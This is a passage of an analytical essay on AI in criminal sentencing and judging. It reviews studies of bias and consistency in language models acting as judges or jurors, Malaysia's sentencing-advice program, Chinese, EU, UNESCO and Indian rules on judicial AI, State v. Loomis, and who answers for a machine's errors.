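These results complicate the claim that language models are consistent. Perry and colleagues found that the models' answers to the same case varied less than the judges' did, but a model that always gives a poor man three years and a rich man two for the same theft is perfectly consistent in that sense. Hu and colleagues found that at higher temperatures the models' answers varied more and fewer of their biases were statistically significant, probably because the extra noise hid them.

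### Reasons that leave out the bias

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* tested the effect of a defendant's sexual orientation in more detail. The researchers collected 3,236 usable sentencing recommendations from six language models, varying the defendant's sexual orientation, the type of offence, the jurisdiction and the prompt. On average, the models recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. The difference was concentrated in scenarios where sexual orientation was relevant to the context. Adding general legal principles to the prompt reduced the difference but did not remove it.

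None of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation, so a judge who read a recommendation and the reasons for it could not have noticed the problem. Finding it requires running the case again with only the orientation changed and comparing the sentences.

A bias in a model is much easier to prove than a bias of the same size in a judge. An auditor can give a model the same case a thousand times and change one word each time, but a judge would remember the case. This advantage matters only if someone runs such audits and can act on the results.

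Researchers also have to decide which details should not affect a sentence, and they don't always choose well. In *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) gave invented Polish theft cases to two old open models, Llama 2 and Mixtral. They varied the defendant's sex and number of children, and the value of the stolen item, from 1,000 to 10,000 zlotys. The sentences differed significantly, particularly for women with children. The researchers treat all three details as legally irrelevant, but stealing ten times as much usually does more harm, so a longer sentence for it would suggest that the model was weighing seriousness.

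*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), a small study by a high-school student, includes a scenario in which either a doctor or a receptionist at a medical practice embezzles money from patients. DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced the doctor to an average of 3.14 years and the receptionist to 2.08, a gap of about 13 months. The gap was about eight months in the human research that Liu uses for comparison. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of GPT-5, it was less than four months, and which offender received the longer sentence varied.

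Liu counts a longer sentence for the doctor as prestige bias. But patients have to trust a doctor more than a receptionist, and a court could reasonably blame the doctor more for abusing that trust. The Americans who thought an embezzling bank teller worse than a street thief seem to have reasoned the same way. DeepSeek's 13-month difference may be too large, but it isn't obvious that there should be no difference.

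Liu's results also show that language models can be very inconsistent. In a lawsuit about discrimination by an employer, Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded employees from $20 million to $325 million, and GPT-5 Thinking from $8 million to $35 million. These figures may be weak evidence about sentencing, because the law usually sets a range for a prison term, while compensation has no obvious upper limit. But the models' ratings of how likely they were to impose a death sentence also varied, from 3 to 9 out of 10.

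### A sympathetic war criminal

Judges, too, respond to things they are legally required to ignore. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested this with 31 US federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal based on a real war-crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or went against it.

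Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions more than precedent did, which is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if they only applied the law. The size of the effects is uncertain because only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy didn't, as was the case with law students in the original research. Posner and Saran tried to get the model to decide more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary written by Claude and edited by Posner and Saran, reports that GPT acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

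Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more closely made GPT-4o a better judge or a worse one. They lean towards worse, partly because it resembled law students, who are not qualified to be judges. Posner repeated the argument in an April 2026 lecture. He asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

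This argument is weak, because students can be worse judges overall and still be better in one respect. If medical students washed their hands more often than experienced surgeons, that would not be a reason for surgeons to wash theirs less. To show that GPT-4o judged worse, one would need evidence that the judges' sensitivity to sympathy led to better decisions.

Posner and Saran also argue, more persuasively, that judges can depart from a rule when following it would have a bad result, while a machine that always follows the rule can't. The American judges who gave shorter sentences for crack cocaine, once the Supreme Court allowed it, made the law less harsh in this way. But this defence doesn't fit the war-crimes experiment well, because a judge who is lenient to a likeable war criminal, but not to an unlikeable one who committed the same crimes, isn't correcting an unjust rule.

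In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran later repeated another experiment, this time with GPT-5 and 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a passenger is injured in a road accident while getting a lift from a friend. The judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a strict rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

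"Correct" here means that the decision followed the law. When the law is a flexible standard, some of the judges' apparent errors may be uses of the discretion it allows.

Sympathy had little effect on GPT-4o and GPT-5 in Posner and Saran's experiments, while many other models changed prison terms because of a defendant's wealth or sexual orientation. Both the models and the tasks were different. Posner and Saran's two experiments asked for a choice between legal outcomes, and the law fairly clearly favored one of them. A sentencing judge instead chooses a number from a wide lawful range. A model can therefore add three months to a sentence because of an irrelevant detail without breaking any rule it might otherwise follow.

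Sentencing also differs because sympathy is sometimes relevant. If a man stole because a violent creditor was threatening his children, the threat makes people feel sorry for him and also makes him less to blame. A model that treated all sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant would overestimate his culpability.

### Language models as jurors

Jurors decide whether someone is guilty, which is a separate question from how serious the crime was. Experiments with mock jurors are still useful here because they compare how people and machines weigh the facts of a case.

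In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to repeat a 2023 experiment about a sexual assault trial. The 24 versions of the case varied the defendant's race (Black or White) and social status (high or low), the number of accusers (one or five), and how long the accuser had waited to report the assault (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model gave 32 responses to each version, for a total of 2,304.

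| | Human mock jurors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of guilt, from 0 to 100 | 58.82 | 63.56 |
| Share of guilty verdicts | 49% | 21% |

The models gave somewhat higher probabilities of guilt than people did, yet they convicted less than half as often. They may have applied a stricter standard of proof. A juror who thinks there is a 64% chance that the defendant is guilty should acquit if the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so on this point the models' verdicts may have followed the law more closely than people's did.

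Both people and models judged the White defendant more harshly and rated guilt as more likely when there were several accusers. How long the accuser waited to report the assault had little effect on people, but the models rated guilt as more likely when the report came sooner. Sun and colleagues conclude that language models may be more consistent than jurors but are not free of bias.

The models did clearly worse in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) than in Perry and colleagues' experiment. The researchers asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four confessions were, from 0 to 10. They then asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 to answer as jurors with the same sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education as the participants. The title refers to an earlier attempt to have models invent their own jurors, in which one model produced Michael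 Scott, the office manager from an American television comedy.

People's ratings differed from the group's average by 2.03 points, so a program that ignored the jurors' profiles and always answered with that average would have been off by the same amount. All three models did worse, with average errors of 2.52 for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini and 3.36 for Claude.

On average, Claude's ratings were 2.34 points too low and Gemini's were 0.81 points too high. If courts used models to assess evidence, a defendant's chances could depend on which one the court chose. Some of the models were less accurate when simulating jurors who were poor, less educated or from an ethnic minority. Harrington and Stillwell then trained an open model on their participants' answers, which made it considerably more accurate.

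Harrington and Stillwell and Perry and colleagues measured distance from a human average in similar ways but got opposite results. One likely reason is that a prison term for rape has a legal range and many published precedents, while nobody publishes ratings of how incriminating a confession is. Playing many different people is also harder than giving one judge's answer. Language models are therefore not always closer to the human average than people are.

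### Statements that backfire

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Cho-Ying Wu, 2026) examines how the newest models respond to what defendants say in court. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 controversial criminal cases, which a practising lawyer checked. Twenty models then played twelve jurors with different political views and decided whether the defendant was guilty and of what. They did this with and without a statement in which the defendant expressed remorse, appealed for sympathy or justified the act.

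A legal expert had placed the possible verdicts on a scale from 0 for "not guilty" to 15 for the gravest crimes. Wu measured the effect of a statement as the change in this score. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Average change in severity | Verdict became milder | Verdict became harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 lower | 15.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.05 higher | 7.4% | 7.0% |
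| GPT-5.5 | 0.11 higher | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.39 higher | 7.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0.59 higher | 11.2% | 18.9% |

In most cases the verdict stayed the same. When it changed, the statement often made the outcome worse for the defendant, as it did on average for 15 of the 20 models. Wu points to research on human juries in which emotional appeals also backfired.

Harsher verdicts can be reasonable. In one case, a woman who stabbed her partner says in her statement that he came at her with a bottle and she reacted. This supports a claim of self-defence, but she also admits stabbing him, so a juror who doubts the self-defence has less reason to acquit her than without the statement. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since Wu didn't set the temperature to zero, and for GPT-5.5 the milder and harsher verdicts almost balance.

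The differences between models matter more for courts. On average, statements helped defendants with Gemini 3 Flash and hurt them with Claude Opus 4.6. Courts using different models could therefore treat the same remorseful defendant differently, as two judges might. The Haifa pilot study found that different models gave consistent sentences, but models that agree on ordinary cases may not agree on cases written to be controversial.

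The jurors' political views also strongly affected the verdicts, and jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds were opposed to their own. Wu had assigned these views in the prompt, so the results show how much the person who writes the prompt can influence the verdicts. They don't show what the models would decide without assigned views. A court would need to know the instructions as well as which model it was using.

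### Have researchers tested newer models?

Wu tested models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no human jurors judged the 500 cases. The experiments that compared named models directly with people used older ones, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The most recent was GPT-5, in the road accident case. None of these experiments included the more capable models that companies have released since.

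Newer models may well get closer to real sentences, particularly if they can look up guidelines, but it is less clear that they will be fairer. Hu and colleagues found that newer or larger models were not less biased, and the one reasoning model they tested, from DeepSeek, was not clearly better than the others. Most of these models were modest, so the pattern may not hold for today's best ones. But if the model that most closely matches the courts is again the most biased, more capable models would make the problem worse.

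A better experiment would give several judges and several current models the same long list of cases, ranging from minor thefts to killings. Some pairs of cases would differ only in a detail everyone agrees is irrelevant, and others only in a detail everyone agrees makes the crime worse. Researchers could then measure how often judges and models respond to the aggravating details and ignore the irrelevant ones, without assuming that the judges' average is right.

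## Where have courts used such systems, and what does the law allow?

Courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using a program to advise on sentences in 2020, years before most experiments with language models. The program compares a case with past ones and recommends a sentence, which the magistrate can follow or ignore.

The idea of using AI to guide sentencing in Sabah and Sarawak came from David Wong, then Chief Judge of the two states. Davidson (2020), in *Sarawak and Sabah courts to use AI to guide sentencing*, reports that Wong wanted to narrow the gaps between sentences and promised to disclose the algorithm. He also imagined kiosks in court lobbies where defendants could look up the sentence they would probably get if they pleaded guilty.

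### The first two sentences

On 19 February 2020, the magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun passed the first sentences with the program's advice in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah. Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020) describes the two cases. A 26-year-old man had pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine. The program recommended nine months in prison, and Kakayun gave him nine. Denis Modili, 43, had pleaded guilty to possessing 0.01 grams. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for less than five months. The program recommended ten, and Kakayun gave him twelve, to run at the same time as an eight-month sentence he was already serving for taking drugs.

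Modili had a sixteenth as much of the drug as the first man, yet the program recommended a longer sentence for him. His other drug conviction may explain this, but then the extra month reflects his record more than the seriousness of what he did. Kakayun added two months for deterrence. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), part of an Oxford University survey of AI in criminal justice, the court wanted to send a message to offenders and would-be offenders. So neither the program's recommendation nor Kakayun's increase was purely a judgement of how wrong the act was.

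### How the recommendation reaches the magistrate

The program at first covered drug possession under section 12 of the Dangerous Drugs Act 1952 and rape under section 376 of the Penal Code. The courts chose these two offences because they had the most data. Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the state government, built the program from cases that courts in the two states decided between 2014 and 2019.

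The magistrate consults the program after a guilty plea or conviction, once the lawyers have argued about the sentence. Simon Siah, a lawyer in Sarawak, explained in The Star's *Justice backed by AI* (2022) that the program shows what percentage of earlier cases ended in prison or a fine, and how long the prison terms or how large the fines were. The magistrate then looks at the facts again and decides.

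The program influences defendants as well as magistrates, since in the first hearings defendants heard the recommendation before the magistrate decided. Wong saw this as a benefit because a defendant who had pleaded guilty could reconsider once he knew the likely sentence. Another lawyer, Kitson Foong, worried that defendants who expected a harsh sentence would choose a trial, which would take everyone more time (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysian Bar troubled over judges using AI for sentencing*, 2021).

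Liew's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* lists the personal details the program considers: employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. The Blavatnik School also lists previous convictions and, in drug cases, the quantity of the drug. Only the quantity measures anything about the harm of the offence. Age can affect culpability, at least for the very young, but it is hard to see how being married or foreign makes possessing a drug more or less wrong, and a past acquittal should not count against anyone.

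The input about harm to victims is crude. Sanghvi, See and colleagues (2022), in *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia*, point out that the program accepts only a yes or no on whether a rape victim suffered psychological distress. A victim who sleeps badly for a month and one who can't leave her home for years both count as "yes".

Nobody outside the project seems to know exactly how the program turns these details into a recommendation. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to hypothesise about it from what the judgment in Modili's case disclosed. They discuss two standard statistical methods. Linear regression could predict the length of a sentence:

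months = b₀ + b₁ × grams + b₂ × age + …

Logistic regression could predict the chance that the court will choose prison over a fine. It adds up the details in the same way to get a total, z, and converts that into a number between 0 and 1:

chance of prison = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

A total of 0 gives a chance of 50%, and a total of 1.4 gives about 80%. In both methods, the computer sets the weights b₁, b₂ and so on to fit the past cases as closely as possible. Suppose courts between 2014 and 2019 sent unemployed defendants to prison more often than employed ones who had done the same thing. The weight for unemployment would then be positive, and the program would recommend prison more often for later unemployed defendants.

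The company removed race from the algorithm to avoid this kind of bias, but other details can partly stand in for race, and nationality is an obvious candidate. If the Khong and Ho hypothesis is right, the program's "80%" means only that courts usually sent such people to prison, not that they deserved it.

### The appeal that settled nothing

Ismail objected in court to the program's use in sentencing Modili, arguing that a court should consider only the material the parties put before it. He also cited two articles of Malaysia's constitution, one protecting personal liberty except where the law allows its removal and one guaranteeing equality before the law. He accepted that the magistrate was free to ignore the recommendation but feared it would influence her anyway. According to New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020), Kakayun replied that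 the program would help her decide, using data based on both sides' arguments.

Wong said he had expected a challenge and that nobody would know whether the program was constitutional until a court tested it. Ismail appealed, and the High Court reduced Modili's sentence. However, Sanghvi and colleagues report that the court gave no reasons, so the appeal left the constitutional question open. It's also unclear whether the High Court considered the program, the magistrate, or both too harsh.

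Ismail also worried about the system's wider influence, telling Chandran (2022) in *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*, "The AI acts like a senior judge." He expected young magistrates to accept its recommendations without question. Chandran writes that the magistrate in Modili's case followed the program's recommendation, but reports from the day and the judgment show that she exceeded it.

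Some evidence counts against Ismail's prediction. Chandran cites an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think-tank, which found that judges followed the recommendation in only a third of the cases. Some gave lighter sentences because of mitigating circumstances, and others gave harsher ones as a deterrent. But the program could still have influenced judges who departed from its recommendation. For example, a magistrate who would have given five months without the program might give nine after it recommended ten.

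The Blavatnik School describes two later rulings, which are set out here with the first two cases:

| Case | Program's recommendation | Magistrate's sentence | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 g of methamphetamine, 2020 | 9 months | 9 months | |
| 0.01 g of methamphetamine (Modili), 2020 | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced, without reasons |
| Voluntarily causing hurt, Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | Fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit | |
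| 0.07 g of methamphetamine, Sandakan, appeal decided 2025 | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

In the Sandakan case, the defendant argued that the ten months the program recommended were excessive. The High Court said the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant, so it had no reason to interfere. This is a normal way to review a sentence, but it meant the court examined what the magistrate did and did not need to ask whether the program's number was sound. If appeal courts keep to this approach, they will usually uphold a sentence based on a bad recommendation as long as the magistrate appears to have been careful.

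### From Borneo to Kuala Lumpur

On 22 July 2021, the Federal Court's Chief Registrar announced a pilot in Peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live. It began the next day in the lower courts of Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam with twenty offences: eight under the Penal Code, eight traffic offences and four drug offences. The plan was to add thirty more offences from August, and the other offences in the courts' electronic records between January and April 2022.

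Mohanakrishnan (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in M’sian courts sends shivers*, reports that the registrar's office described the program as a "quick guide and reference". The Bar Council, which represents lawyers in Peninsular Malaysia, complained that it had never received the guideline and so had lost the chance to collect comments from criminal lawyers. The courts in Sabah and Sarawak had consulted lawyers first, but Ismail thought they had not done so properly.

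One lawyer who did not object, Purshotaman Puvanendran, told Mohanakrishnan that prosecutors already tell courts the usual sentences for an offence, and that the program only makes this faster. The comparison is partly fair, but a defence lawyer can answer a prosecutor's list by pointing out that the cases on it were worse. The Star reported in 2022 that lawyers and the public had no access to the program. Foong Cheng Leong of the Bar Council wanted Parliament to amend the Criminal Procedure Code to give them access, so they could challenge a recommendation that didn't fit the case. He gave the example of a theft of milk powder to feed a starving child, which a program might treat like the theft of a phone for resale.

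The judiciary has defended the program on the same grounds since the beginning. Abang Iskandar, who succeeded Wong, told Liew that judges had been giving different sentences for similar offences, and that reading the past cases lawyers submit takes at least an hour, while the program takes a few minutes. Judges can depart from the recommendation because the program may not capture what is unusual about a case. By 2022, the Bar's president, Karen Cheah, had accepted the idea in principle, provided the program remained a guideline.

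The Blavatnik School reports that when the program expanded to Peninsular Malaysia, its recommendations there were based on sentences from Sabah and Sarawak. The level of punishment is partly a local convention, so if courts in those two states had punished theft more harshly than courts in Kuala Lumpur, the program would have made sentencing more consistent by making Kuala Lumpur's sentences harsher.

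The trial in the peninsula ended in April 2022. In June 2022, The Star reported that plans for wider use there were still being developed. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) describes the tools as being gradually introduced across the peninsula. The Blavatnik School, whose information dates from July 2026, classes their use as nationwide but also says that courts in "several states" have begun using them. It found few reported cases.

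Malaysia still has no rules specific to AI in criminal proceedings. General codes of ethics require judges to decide independently and diligently, which plausibly rules out copying a recommendation without thought. The government is preparing an AI bill, but its published plans contain nothing on criminal procedure. Judges already have a guide on AI. The Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid, announced a practice direction on AI for lawyers and court officers, according to Malaysiakini's *司法机关将发AI新实务指示，规范律师法庭官员使用* (2026). He said that technology must never decide what is just, and cited Malaysia's abolition of the mandatory death penalty in 2023 as an example of why judges need discretion.

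### China: software that also watches the judge

Estonia's justice ministry denied in February 2022 that it was developing a robot judge, and in China the official rule is that human judges decide. Press reports sometimes describe courts as having gone much further. Chandran's article, for example, mentions "robot judges in Estonia" and "AI judges in Chinese courts".

Chinese courts have used software to suggest sentences since at least 2006, when a district court in Zibo, in Shandong province, had such a program. Later systems, such as one that Hainan province's courts introduced in 2017, pick out the relevant facts from case documents, find similar cases and propose a sentence.

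Sentencing guidelines from the Supreme People's Court make this easier than in most countries, because they already resemble a formula. The judge starts with a baseline that depends on the crime and its scale, then adds and subtracts percentages for other factors. Suppose the baseline for a fraud is 40 months. If the judge takes off 30% because the offender turned himself in and adds 20% because he is a repeat offender, the result is

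40 × (1 − 0.30 + 0.20) = 36 months

The judge can then adjust this by up to 20%, to between about 29 and 43 months. If no sentence in that range seems right, the case goes to a committee of senior judges. A program can do the arithmetic, but someone has to decide whether the defendant's surrender was worth 30% or 10%, and a program that proposes these percentages goes well beyond arithmetic. As in Malaysia, the result reflects both the seriousness of the crime and things that happened before or after it.

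In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields. The Opinions prohibit AI from making decisions in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI results serve only as a reference, and whoever decides the case is responsible for the decision. Judges may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

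The same document encourages courts to use AI to draft judgments, find similar cases and warn of judgments that deviate from the usual pattern. These warnings complicate a judge's freedom to reject a program's proposed sentence. If the program proposes four years and the judge gives two, another program may flag the sentence as an anomaly for a supervisor to review. Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and colleagues (2021) describe in *Automating Fairness?* how Chinese courts use such pattern analysis to monitor judges and standardise their decisions. They warn that the data are incomplete, that many of the algorithms are untested and that the technology could weaken judges' authority.

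Warnings of this kind can catch bribery and carelessness, and a judge with a good reason for an unusual sentence should be able to explain it. Still, judges may have to explain a sentence only when it departs from the pattern, which puts pressure on them to follow the pattern even if the law bans machine decisions.

### State v. Loomis

The leading American ruling concerned a different kind of program. Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses an interview and criminal history to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. COMPAS rated him high risk on every scale. The judge cited the risk scores among the reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced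 him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

COMPAS produces risk scores. It did not compare fleeing the police with other crimes or measure how much harm Loomis had done, and it would have given him the same scores for a trivial conviction if his answers and history had been the same. So the case is not an example of a machine weighing the seriousness of a crime, although people often cite it in debates about AI judges.

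Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process. He said he couldn't check their accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. He also objected that the scores described groups of people like him, when he had a right to an individual sentence, and that they took his sex into account. In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the scores, and that the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

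The Wisconsin court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the scores may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge has to explain what other factors support the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must also warn the judge of several things:

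- The company keeps its method secret.
- The scores rest on group data and can't identify a particular person as dangerous.
- Some studies have questioned whether the program rates minority offenders as too risky.
- Nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its makers designed it for decisions by the prison service after sentencing.

A program that weighed a robbery and recommended four years would help determine how severe the sentence should be, which the court did not allow COMPAS to do. The court might still allow such a program, because one of its concerns was that COMPAS was not built for sentencing. The secrecy objection would still apply, because a defendant who can't find out why a program rated his crime as grave can correct the facts it used but can't challenge the weight it gave them.

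### Europe's rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows some uses of AI, which it calls "high-risk", only under certain conditions. Annex III lists these uses, including AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. This covers a program that reads the facts of a robbery and recommends a sentence, but not purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments.

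Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory introduction, contains the clearest sentence about who should judge. AI may support judges but should not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts to interpret a law but don't create duties on their own. The binding part on human control is Article 14, which mostly concerns how developers must design a high-risk system. The person overseeing it has to be able to

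- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or to override or reverse its output, and
- stop it.

Under Article 26, whoever uses the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A court that gave an untrained magistrate thirty seconds per recommendation would have trouble showing that it met these requirements. But Articles 14 and 26 concern what overseers are able to do, and don't require a judge to spend any particular time on a case or to write down why she accepted the recommendation.

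An older law, the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in criminal justice, comes closer to a ban. It requires member states to prohibit decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have adverse legal effects on someone, as a prison sentence does. However, Article 11 allows exceptions authorised by EU or national law, as long as the person can at least get a human to intervene. Under this wording, a legislature could let a program set the initial sentence and give the defendant a human judge on request, though constitutional rights to a judge might still prevent this.

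Courts don't yet have to comply with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that they have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

### UNESCO, India and other courts

In December 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals. They treat AI as an aid to judges and leave the decision to a human who oversees the system and checks its output. This follows UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, under which AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility. Courts can adopt or ignore the guidelines. Malaysia has not formally adopted them, according to the Blavatnik School.

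India is considering much stricter rules. On 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court of India's *Seeking views/suggestions of all stakeholders and the general public* (2026) invited comments on draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, which start from the principle of "human primacy". The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes the draft's central clause, that "no judicial outcome shall be reached through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". The clause also rules out decisions based solely on AI-generated information or analysis.

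According to The Pioneer, Regulation 20 also forbids using AI to reach judicial outcomes, including sentences. Without that ban, the word "alone" would allow a judge to read a recommendation of four years, glance at the file, agree, and claim that the algorithm had not acted alone. Business Standard's *SC releases draft rules for use of AI in courts* (2026) adds that the draft bars AI from influencing judges' deliberations and bars opaque risk scores, which would exclude COMPAS. Under the draft, judges could not excuse a wrong decision by pointing to an AI error.

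The draft does allow AI for legal research and for summarising judgments. Hindustan Times' *What Supreme Court’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts mean* (2026) describes a general presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly, with outputs that are only advisory and subject to the judge's independent scrutiny. It is hard to say whether the draft would allow a tool like Malaysia's. It would probably forbid the tool from recommending a sentence of ten months. A list of forty similar cases with a median sentence of ten months looks like research, but it gives the judge nearly the same number.

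The rules are not in force. In mid-June, the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) gave people more time to comment on them. Later coverage, such as Jagran's Hindi-language report (2026) on AI in Indian courts, still describes them as a draft.

Senior judges elsewhere have taken softer positions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) summarises a statement by senior UK judges that AI should support judicial decisions, not replace them. Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, gave a more detailed view in a speech in October 2026. According to the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), he thinks the case for AI is strongest when it gathers information, weaker when it analyses the material or proposes an outcome, and weakest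 when it formulates the judge's reasons. On this view, a program that finds similar robberies is easier to justify than one that recommends a four-year sentence, and one that also writes the explanation is the hardest.

### When a judge signs without reading

If a program recommends four years for a robber and a busy judge signs the sentence without looking at the file, the sentence formally complies with a rule that only bans decisions by machines, because a human signed it. The rules differ in what else they require.

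| Rule | Can a machine pass sentence by itself? | What the judge has to do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | No, the magistrate passes sentence | Decide independently and diligently, under general ethics codes | The codes bind; no rule is specific to AI |
| China's 2022 opinions | No | Make the decision and take responsibility for it; no set procedure for checking | Official policy for all courts |
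| *Loomis* | No, and COMPAS scores can't determine severity | Give independent reasons for the sentence | Binding in Wisconsin |
| EU AI Act | No, according to recital 61 | Be able to understand, question and override the output | High-risk duties apply from December 2027 |
| EU directive of 2016 | Not unless a law allows it with safeguards | Intervene, at least if the defendant asks | In force through national laws |
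| UNESCO guidelines | No | Oversee the system and check its output | Voluntary |
| India's draft | No, and AI can't be used for sentencing | Scrutinise any AI output independently | Not yet in force |

A signature alone doesn't satisfy any of these rules, but under most of them the busy judge would be hard to catch. China's opinions make him responsible but don't prescribe how he should check. The EU's Article 14 is satisfied if he could have overridden the program, even if he didn't. India's draft would forbid what he did, but the sentence he signed would look the same as one he had thought about for an hour.

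*Loomis* requires judges to give reasons that would support the sentence without the score, which an appeal court can then examine. This is probably the most practical of the requirements, since a judge who has not read the file will find it hard to write reasons that fit the case. It was more reliable in 2016 than it is now, because a language model can read the file and write plausible reasons for a four-year sentence in a few seconds. A court that uses the reasons as evidence that the judge reviewed the case therefore also has to know who wrote them.

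## Who is answerable when the machine's judgement is wrong?

When a judge follows a program's recommendation and the sentence turns out to be too long, the judge can blame the program, the company that built it can blame the judge, and the court administration can blame both. Who should answer for the sentence depends partly on what went wrong.

The program may have the facts wrong, for instance if a clerk records that a robber held a knife and camera footage later shows that he held a phone. Or it may have the right facts but give one of them the wrong weight, such as by adding two years for a knife when one year would be right. It may also treat similar cases differently, for example by giving a robber five years instead of four because he is unemployed.

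A defendant can prove a factual error with ordinary evidence, such as video footage. To show that the program treats similar cases differently, his lawyer can run his case through it twice, changing only his job, if the court gives her access.

Errors in weighing the seriousness of a crime are the hardest to prove, because no later event can reveal them. Nothing a robber does after his release can show whether using a knife should have added one year or two to his sentence. Risk scores, by contrast, can be checked against what happens later. If a program gives each of 100 people a 60% chance of reoffending and only 20 of them do, it has overestimated the risk.

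Sometimes there may be no exact answer. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) argues that the reasons for two options often don't make either one better or the two equally good. Kozlovski takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but they are hardly equal in value. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter. Similarly, the reasons may rule out sentences of both six months and fifteen years for a knife robbery without settling whether three and a half years is better than four and a half.

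A program could set sentences that are too harsh without any of them being reduced on appeal. In England and Wales, the Court of Appeal generally shortens a sentence only if it is manifestly excessive or wrong in principle. If a program adds six months to every robbery sentence, each sentence may still be within the range that the court accepts, yet over 10,000 robberies this adds 5,000 years in prison. The reasons for a sentence may not settle whether those six months should be added, in which case adding them is not strictly an error. But somebody still chose to add them for 10,000 people, who can fairly ask why.

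### One error in ten thousand cases

Suppose a judge overrates the seriousness of knife robbery and makes each sentence a year too long. If she sentences 100 robbers during her career, together they serve 100 extra years. If courts used a program with the same fault in sentencing 10,000 robbers, the total would be 10,000 extra years.

It would be fairer to compare the program with the 100 judges who would otherwise hear those cases. Suppose half of them are a year too harsh and the other half are a year too lenient. Then 5,000 robbers serve a year too long, so the judges add half as many undeserved years as the program does. Their errors are also easier to notice. A lawyer can show that one judge's sentences are a year longer than her colleagues', but if the same program recommends every sentence, no sentence stands out from the rest.

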